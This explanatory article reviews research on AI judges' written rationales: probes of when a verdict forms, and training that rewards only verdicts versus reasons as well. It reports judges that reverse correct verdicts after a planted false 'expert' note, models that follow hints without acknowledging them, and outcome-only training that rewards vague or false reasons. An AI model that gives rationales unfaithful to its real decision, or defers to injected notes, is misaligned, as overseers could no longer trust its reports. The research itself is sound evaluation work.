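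GPT-5.6 Terra still gave a one-sided verdict on 27 of these claims, and in 18 of those cases its own list included evidence for the other side. The same was true for 23 of Claude Sonnet 5's 33 one-sided verdicts. It was less common for two open models, at 27 of 58 and 13 of 37. Some opposing evidence may be too weak to matter, so not every case is a contradiction. But the typical case had two opposing items, and the dataset's annotators had labelled the evidence as conflicting.

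Listing the evidence corrected at most about half of the original errors. For GPT-5.6 Terra, it reduced one-sided verdicts on conflicting evidence from 44 to 27. But it also raised false "conflicting" verdicts from 9 to 20 on 100 claims whose evidence pointed one way, which means much of the gain came from the model answering "conflicting" more often.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) found clearer contradictions. The judges in this study assessed the work of AI agents and could run code, query databases and inspect files before deciding. The researchers added a false note saying that an expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion. Depending on the judge and the task, the note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct without it.

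A panel of three models compared the judge's text with and without the note to find out what had gone wrong. In 67% of the overturned verdicts for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.7, the judge had investigated properly and written down the correct conclusion before reversing it. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been transferred, then failed the work. A program that reads only the verdict would miss this contradiction, which a person could notice by reading the whole text. The two open models more often stopped investigating too early or invented evidence.

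Requiring Sonnet 4.6 to cite specific evidence for each requirement lowered the share of overturned verdicts only from 18% to 16%. This suggests that the success of Proof-Before-Preference on nearly equal summaries may not carry over to other tasks. Telling the judge not to defer to earlier opinions lowered the share to 5%, but the note then led the judge to correct only 12% of its wrong verdicts, down from 30%.

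Reasoning models show a similar pattern outside judging. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026), Qwen3-32B answered multiple-choice questions under pressure to change its answers. When it first switched to a wrong answer, its reasoning still reached the correct one in about half of cases.

### Looking for the verdict before the rationale

If a model's answer is fixed before it starts to explain, the explanation may only justify that answer. Researchers check for this with a probe, a simple classifier used to predict the answer from the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally).

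*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that probes could predict a model's final answer before it began its reasoning. Shifting the model's activations in the direction the probes had found changed the answer, so the probes had detected something that influenced the answer. When the researchers pushed a model towards a wrong answer this way, its reasoning sometimes contained false statements, conclusions that didn't follow, or both. The models were answering general questions, not acting as judges.

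*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) separates information about the final answer from information about the words the model is about to write. A probe that succeeds by detecting only information about the upcoming words hasn't found an early decision.

Two studies have looked inside judges, but at the point where they give the verdict. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026), four small judges compared two answers, writing brief reasoning, a confidence rating and then a verdict. Swapping the order of the answers reversed between 31% and 50% of the verdicts. A probe that read the activations just before the verdict could partly predict which verdicts would reverse. Given one that would reverse and one that would not, the probe rated the first as more likely to reverse 62% to 85% of the time, depending on the judge.

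Predictions of reversals from the judge's activations were 6 to 11 percentage points better than predictions from its stated confidence, the verdict probabilities, the lengths of the answers and the choice itself. The activations therefore contained information about the effect of order that these measures lacked. Shaik and colleagues did not try to predict reversals from the wording of the rationale, so the study doesn't show whether a reader could have noticed the problem.

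Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested 50 judges on pairs in which the worse answer looks better. The verdicts matched human labels only 45.6% of the time, but probes trained on the judges' activations matched the labels 84.6% of the time. The probes still matched 68.6% of the time after the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features. Probes gave no advantage on two tasks in which judges scored single answers against a rubric, which is closer to what Prometheus does.

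Mukherjee and Sitaram also changed the activations of 41 judges during a run. Changes just past the middle layers of the network could already alter the verdict. They stress that these experiments show that the information is present and that certain activations can influence the verdict, but not that the judge normally uses this information to decide.

For a rationale-first judge, the most informative activations are those before the first word of the rationale, and neither study recorded them. Comparing them with activations at the end of the first sentence would also show whether a judge like Prometheus makes much of its decision in that sentence. Even if the early activations predicted the score, the rationale could still matter, because the model might need to write it to reach that score.

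### When an incomplete rationale is still useful

Language models in general often give incomplete explanations. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues biased models towards particular answers and found that the models' reasoning justified those answers without mentioning the bias. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put hints in prompts and found that newer reasoning models often followed a hint but seldom acknowledged it.

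*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, and that a model may mention a hint only to reject it, so counting mentions can be misleading. Even deciding whether a text acknowledges a hint is difficult. Human annotators agreed with only 36% of the acknowledgements that gpt-oss-20b reported, compared with 80% for GPT-4o.

An incomplete rationale can also reveal the cause of a particular error. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) had judges grade answers against reference answers that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The researchers read 50 cases in which a judge was right when it answered directly but wrong when it reasoned first. In all 50, the reasoning showed that the judge had relied on its own knowledge instead of the reference. The researchers chose cases in which reasoning had changed the verdict,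 so rationales may be less revealing in other cases.

Sam needs to know whether fixing the two casual phrases would raise the score. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tests whether explanations of why a request was denied are useful in this way. An explanation can give a true reason and still be poor advice if the request would also fail for another reason. Three judges rated 84% to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness, but these ratings were little better than chance at identifying which explanations would lead to approval if acted on. When asked directly whether changing the stated facts would be enough for approval, one of the judges separated the useful explanations from the rest almost perfectly.

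Sam can check this by replacing "No worries" and "Thanks a bunch", leaving everything else unchanged, and having the judge score both versions several times. If the average score hardly rises, something else is keeping it low. If it rises to nearly 5, the rationale was enough to guide the revision, even if something the rationale didn't mention also influenced the judge.

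## What happens to rationales when only the verdict is rewarded?

Judges like Prometheus learn to write rationales by copying a teacher model's text. Since 2025, many developers have used reinforcement learning instead. The judge writes several rationales for the same input, each ending in a verdict, and training makes the ones with the correct verdict more likely. Developers then need only a label showing which response is better, not a written rationale. But an outcome-only reward, which depends on the verdict alone, also reinforces bad reasons that happen to end in the right verdict.

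### How the reward reaches the rationale

Suppose a judge compares Sam's email with the more formal reference answer, and a person has marked the formal draft as better. The judge writes four judgments:

| Rationale | Verdict | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No worries" and "Thanks a bunch" are too casual for a manager. | Formal draft | 1 | +0.58 |
| The formal draft is well written. | Formal draft | 1 | +0.58 |
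| Only the formal draft ends with the sender's name. | Formal draft | 1 | +0.58 |
| Sam's draft sounds friendlier. | Sam's draft | 0 | −1.73 |

The advantage determines how strongly training changes the probability of a judgment. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the algorithm in most of these studies, computes it by comparing the judgments with each other:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

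Here the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Training raises the probability of every token in the first three judgments, including the rationales. It reinforces the vague second rationale as strongly as the first, and does the same for the third, which is false because both drafts end with Sam's name. If all four verdicts had been correct, every advantage would be zero and the judge would learn nothing from this pair.

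*Judging the Justification* expresses the problem as a formula. The average outcome-only reward is

Σ p(rationale | input) × p(correct verdict | input, rationale) = p(correct verdict | input)

where the sum covers all possible rationales. Two judges that are right equally often therefore earn the same reward, however different their reasons are. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, add that a verdict has only two possible values. A model rarely guesses the answer to a hard maths problem, but a judge that guesses between two responses is right half the time.

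### Early methods with pairs of judgments

In 2024, researchers trained judges on pairs of judgments with direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a better judgment j⁺ and a worse one j⁻, the loss is

L = −log σ(β × [log(p(j⁺) / p₀(j⁺)) − log(p(j⁻) / p₀(j⁻))])

where p₀ is the probability before training, β is a constant and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). The loss falls when the better judgment gains probability relative to the worse one.

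Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* to train a judge called Con-J. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model judged each pair of answers eight times, and the researchers paired judgments that reached the correct verdict with ones that didn't. They also told the model which answer to favour and had it write a judgment to match, so that every input gave at least one pair of judgments. On writing tasks, accuracy rose from 53.6% to 72.4%, compared with about 69% for a scalar reward model trained on the same preferences. Fine-tuning on the correct judgments alone reached only 54.6%, so most of the gain depended on including the wrong judgments in training.

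Rationales made Con-J more robust to biased training data. The researchers added a misleading pattern to the training data, such as making the better answers longer, and reversed the pattern in the test data. When the pattern was common in training, the judge with rationales did much better than one without them. On ordinary test data, the two did about equally well.

In the same study, GPT-4o rated Con-J's rationales at five points in training and found them increasingly correct but less and less consistent with the judge's verdicts. In one example, soldiers have to lay a 2,000-metre line in five days and average 350 metres a day for the first three. One answer gives 700 metres a day for the last two days, and the other gives 475, which is right. Con-J chose the right answer, but its rationale described both answers as accurate and compared their presentation. Ye and colleagues suspect that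 the verdicts improved faster than the rationales because the training labels covered only the verdicts.

Trivedi, Gulati and colleagues (2024), in *Self-rationalization improves LLM as a fine-grained judge*, used DPO with preference pairs chosen by score. They started from a Llama-3.1-8B judge trained on the Prometheus 2 data, had it score each response ten times, and paired judgments that had the correct score with ones at least two points away. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 68% to 76%. A judge fine-tuned on scores alone reached 72%, but it had no DPO training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rationales. Annotators slightly preferred the new rationales to the starting judge's, choosing them 55% of the time.

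### J1 and Think-J

Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained judges at Meta with GRPO on 22,000 pairs of responses. They made the labels without human annotators. For 5,000 maths problems, the worse response had a wrong final answer. For 17,000 requests from chatbot users, a model altered the request and answered the altered version, which gave a worse response to the original. The reward was 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after training:

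| Test | Llama 8B | J1 8B | Llama 70B | J1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 69.5 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 93.3 |
| RM-Bench (subtle errors and differences in style) | 54.0 | 73.4 | 69.5 | 82.7 |
| JudgeBench, correct in both orders | 32.3 | 42.0 | 48.6 | 60.0 |
| PPE Preference (votes by chatbot users) | 56.4 | 60.3 | 65.9 | 66.3 |

The gains are large except on the human votes, where the 70-billion-parameter judge hardly improved. A judge of that size trained on the same data with DPO did about as well on RewardBench (93.8%) but worse on JudgeBench (56.6%).

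Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a judge to score single responses from 0 to 10, although their data contained only comparisons. It earned a reward when it gave the better response the higher score. On a set of questions with checkable answers, the 8-billion-parameter version scored the better response higher in 53.8% of pairs, while the standard J1 judge of that size chose the better response in 39.1% of pairs regardless of which response came first. But the reward depends only on which score is higher, so a score has no fixed meaning, as with a scalar reward model.

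During training, the J1 judges learned to list criteria, write their own reference answers and recheck the responses. These steps look useful, but the comparison with the original Llama models can't show how much they helped.

Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Think-J*, provide more comparisons. They first fine-tuned models on just 707 difficult examples with reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, then used GRPO on about 10,000 human preferences, mainly rewarding correct verdicts. These are the accuracies on RewardBench:

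| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 77.4% |
| The 707 examples only | 76.5% | 80.0% |
| Fine-tuning on verdicts, no reasoning | 54.6% | 83.5% |
| Scalar reward model | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Think-J | 84.1% | 85.3% |

Think-J was best for both models, but each time a method without written reasoning came within two points. Think-J's main advantage may be reliability, since each of the other two methods failed badly with one of the models. On another dataset, the researchers trained judges on groups of preferences that differed in quality. With the worst labels, the scalar model did worse than guessing, while Think-J remained fairly stable.

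### Counting the reasons that a judge shares with people

J1 and Think-J show that reinforcement learning can improve verdicts. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines how it affects the reasons. The researchers, from Alibaba's Qwen team and two Chinese universities, compared judges' reasons with human ones using HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts explained their preferences between pairs of responses.

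GPT-5 split each explanation into separate reasons and removed general remarks and repetition. The researchers kept examples with three to seven reasons. They also built a set of 207 creative-writing examples with new annotators. In the test, a judge lists five reasons in order of importance before giving its verdict. Another language model then compares each human reason with each of the judge's reasons and scores the match between 0 and 1.

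Each reason can count in only one match. Suppose a person gives four reasons for preferring the formal draft of Sam's email:

- "No worries" is too casual.
- "Thanks a bunch" is too casual.
- "Dear" is a better opening than "Hi".
- "Would it be possible" is a politer way to ask.

If the judge writes that Sam's draft contains slang such as "No worries" and "Thanks a bunch", this covers two human reasons but counts as one match. Without this rule, a judge could do well with a single broad reason. A program finds the set of matches with the highest total value, S, and computes

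rationale consistency = average over all examples of (S ÷ number of human reasons)

If the judge fully matches two of the four reasons, its value for this example is 2/4 = 0.5. Extra reasons don't lower the value, so the test limits every judge to five.

One of the paper's examples shows how two judges can give the same verdict for different reasons. A user asked for advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the response that the expert preferred. o3 found that the other response left out the game's name and exceeded the limit, and its rationale matched three of the expert's four reasons. o3-mini's rationale matched none of them. It praised the emoji and a heading that gave the length as under 100 characters, but didn't check the length.

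Across the whole test, o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best of the 19 models had a consistency of only about 0.4. That score is hard to interpret without knowing how often two people would give the same reasons. The results were nearly identical whether Qwen3 or DeepSeek-R1 was used for the matching.

### More accurate verdicts, worse reasons

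Wang and colleagues then trained judges with GRPO in two ways that differed only in the reward. One reward depended on the verdict alone, and the other also depended on how well the reasons matched the human ones:

| Measure | Before training | Outcome-only reward | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 0.2505 | 0.2108 | 0.3718 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 0.2385 | 0.1677 | 0.2526 |
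| Reasons that praise one response without comparing | 17.76% | 61.97% | 0.05% |

The outcome-only reward lowered consistency by about a sixth on HelpSteer3 and by almost a third on creative writing. The two judges earned nearly the same reward for their verdicts during training, so that reward did not show that the rationales were getting worse.

The reasons also became less specific after training with the outcome-only reward. Before training, most pointed to particular evidence, such as the location of an error. Afterward, more were general statements, such as "the code has a logical error" or "Response B is more detailed". One-sided praise increased most. The researchers suspect that the judge often picks a winner and then praises it, but they did not examine when it decides.

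They attribute the decline to the effort of checking. Counting the characters in an advertisement takes many tokens and seldom changes the verdict, so a judge can earn almost the same reward by relying on simpler clues. The reward also does nothing to preserve specific reasons, because a vague rationale gets the same reward as a precise one if both lead to the correct verdict, as in the example with Sam's email.

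### How the combined reward works

The combined reward multiplies a score for the reasons by a score for the verdict:

reward = average precision × verdict

The verdict counts as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Average precision depends on how many human reasons the judge matches and how early in its list they appear:

average precision = (sum of the precision at each matching rank) ÷ number of human reasons

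The precision at a rank is the share of the judge's reasons up to that point that match a human reason. Suppose the judge gives these reasons for preferring the formal draft:

| Rank | Judge's reason | Matches a human reason? | Precision at this rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "No worries" is too casual. | Yes | 1/1 |
| 2 | The formal draft is more professional. | No | not counted |
| 3 | The formal draft opens with "Dear". | Yes | 2/3 |
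| 4 | The formal draft is clearer. | No | not counted |

With four human reasons, the average precision is

(1 + 2/3) / 4 ≈ 0.42

The judge gets a reward of 0.42 if it then chooses the formal draft and 0 if it chooses Sam's. If the same two matches were at ranks 3 and 4, the reward would be (1/3 + 2/4) / 4 ≈ 0.21, so the judge is rewarded for putting the most important reasons first. A correct verdict with no matching reason gets 0. Rewards can still differ when all the verdicts in a group are correct, so the judge can learn to prefer the better reasons.

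Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding only the rationale, and the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted it. In the example, the judge could list all four faults in Sam's draft, choose that draft and still earn the full reward.

The combined reward produced more accurate verdicts as well as better reasons:

| Judge | RM-Bench, outcome-only | RM-Bench, combined | JudgeBench, outcome-only | JudgeBench, combined |
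|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 83.6% | 86.7% | 70.0% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 84.9% | 87.1% | 75.7% | 82.0% |

This is strong evidence that supervising the reasons can improve a judge. But the combined reward also gave the judge extra information by drawing on the experts' explanations as well as their preferences. Part of the gain may come from that information, regardless of whether the written rationales improved.

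The researchers then used both 30-billion-parameter judges to train a chat model. On creative writing in the Arena Hard v2 benchmark, the chat model scored 41.1% before this training, 62.0% after training with the outcome-only judge and 69.1% after training with the combined-reward judge. On difficult general requests, the scores were 12.6%, 19.1% and 21.2%. The confidence intervals for 19.1% and 21.2% overlap, so the combined-reward judge's advantage is clear only for creative writing.

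### Do other studies find the same decline?

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an independent replication. It measures how often a judge reaches the correct verdict but gives a rationale that misses the main reason for it. In the paper's example, someone writes that a presentation went terribly, and the judge correctly picks the kinder reply, but only because it has a bulleted list.

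The researchers trained Qwen3 judges with an outcome-only reward and with a reward that required both a correct verdict and a matching rationale. The table shows the share of correct verdicts whose rationale missed the main reason:

| Judge and reward | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 45.8% | 24.6% | 45.2% |
| 8B, outcome-only | 44.6% | 25.9% | 47.4% |
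| 8B, verdict and rationale | 34.6% | 21.7% | 34.9% |
| 14B, before training | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| 14B, outcome-only | 46.9% | 29.0% | 45.7% |
| 14B, verdict and rationale | 29.2% | 14.6% | 26.9% |

Rewarding only the verdict made the 14-billion-parameter judge's reasons clearly worse on all three tests but hardly changed the smaller judge's. On HelpSteer3, the larger judge's accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, while the share of pairs where it got both the verdict and the reason right fell from 44.5% to 40.1%. More than one research team has therefore found this decline, but it doesn't happen every time.

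The two studies use different standards. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write the reference rationales and decide whether a judge's rationale matched them. For two of the three tests, it wrote the references from the correct label alone. When Gemini 3 Pro was itself tested as a judge, it had the lowest rate of missed reasons, at 5.6% on HelpSteer3, which may partly reflect agreement with its own writing. The researchers acknowledge that a verdict can have several valid reasons, but they think this matters little in practice because other strong models also rarely missed the main reason.

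The results support the idea that a judge's reasons matter when it trains other models. Qwen3-14B, before any new training, and RRM-32B, a specialised judge, were about equally accurate on HelpSteer3. But RRM-32B missed the main reason for 59.0% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. A chat model improved when trained with Qwen3-14B as its judge, but got much worse with RRM-32B. Across the judges in the study, the chat model's final performance correlated at 0.947 with the share of HelpSteer3 pairs that the judge got right for the right reason, and at only 0.366 with plain accuracy. The study used few judges, and several were versions of the same two models.

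An answer-only reward may do less harm to the agreement between a rationale and its own verdict. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) compared ways of training models that judge persuasion in images. Models that copied a teacher's rationales gave verdicts that matched their own rationales about 7 percentage points more often than models trained with an answer-only reward, and about 9 points more often than untrained models. The answer-only reward therefore did not reduce agreement, unlike in Con-J, where agreement declined. The teacher had written its rationales to fit the correct answers, so copying them also taught the models to keep rationale and verdict consistent.

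### When few people have written down their reasons

The combined reward needs human explanations, which are scarce. Li and colleagues tried to learn from a small number of them in October 2026. Of their 60,000 pairs, 12,000 came with a human critique and the rest had only a label. A helper model learned from the critiques to list the points that a good rationale should cover, then did the same for the other pairs. A second helper marked each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's rationale. With m, u and e as the numbers of points under these three labels, the quality of a rationale is

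q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

If a rationale covers two points correctly, leaves one out and gets one wrong, q is 4/7, or about 0.57. An incorrect point lowers q more than a missing one does. The reward is 1 + λq for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, where λ sets the weight of the reasons. Unlike the multiplied reward, this reward is always above zero when the verdict is correct.

The method, EnGRICH, also helps when every verdict in a group is wrong. The judge receives the list of points and the faults in one of its rationales, but not the correct verdict, and tries again. If the new verdict is right, the new attempt replaces the failed one.

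Li and colleagues compared several rewards on seven benchmarks, including one based on rationale consistency. These are the average accuracies:

| Reward | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Outcome-only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Verdict and rationale consistency | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

Rewarding rationale consistency did not beat the outcome-only reward here, which seems to contradict the earlier study. But the consistency reward requires human critiques, so the judge using it trained on only 12,000 pairs, while the outcome-only judge trained on all 60,000. The result reflects the shortage of human critiques more than the choice of reward.

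EnGRICH's reward for rationales improved both rationales and verdicts. Without it, the share of the Gemma judge's correct verdicts that had unreliable rationales rose from 17.1% to 25.8%, and accuracy fell on six of the seven benchmarks. Training a chat model with the full EnGRICH judge raised its score on an instruction-following test from 84.8% to 87.1%, whereas training with a judge rewarded only for its verdicts lowered the score to 83.7%.

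*Judging the Justification* uses no human explanations. Its method, DeCert, uses language models to check whether the statements in a rationale are valid, whether they cover the important differences between the responses, and whether they support the verdict. The overall quality score is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so a serious weakness in one area has a large effect. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give about 0.43, compared with an ordinary average of 0.63.

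DeCert then finds inputs for which all the sampled verdicts are correct, pairs the best rationale with the worst, and trains the judge on these pairs with DPO. An outcome-only reward gives the judge nothing to learn from on such inputs. Adding the pairs to outcome-only training raised a Llama judge's accuracy, counting only verdicts that were right in both orders, from 46.7% to 52.9% on RM-Bench and from 39.1% to 42.6% on JudgeBench. On the Qwen team's HelpSteer3 examples, a score for how well rationales matched human reasons was 0.206 before training, 0.221 after DeCert training without the pairs, and 0.262 with them. DeCert had not used any human reasons.

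### Does matching human reasons make a rationale faithful?

Wang and colleagues call a correct verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, that term usually refers to a model that hides its real aims during training. Nothing in these experiments suggests that the judges had hidden aims or intended to mislead anyone. o3-mini chose the right advertisement but gave poor reasons, perhaps only because it did not check the length.

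Rationale consistency also doesn't measure faithfulness. A judge swayed by Sam's job title, as in the earlier example, could still list every reason a person would give and have perfect consistency. A judge that prefers longer answers and states this in its rationale is giving a faithful reason, but it gets no consistency reward for that reason if the human expert never mentioned length. The combined reward would train it to stop mentioning length, whether or not it stopped preferring long answers.

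The judges' higher accuracy suggests that training changed more than their wording. *Judging the Justification* provides further evidence from an experiment that edited one response in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important fact about it. With DeCert, 88.9% of a Llama judge's rationales took the change into account, up from 64.5%, and 11.1% repeated a claim that was no longer true, down from 34.0%. The rationales therefore followed the text more closely, but the paper says its tests don't establish whether the rationales reflect how the model decides.

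A better test would combine this training with the false labels from the experiments on dates and authors. Researchers could give an outcome-only judge and a combined-reward judge the same pairs, swap the labels, and count how many verdicts change and how often the reasons mention the label. If the combined-reward judge changed its verdicts as often as the outcome-only judge but never mentioned the label, its reasons would look more human without being more faithful.
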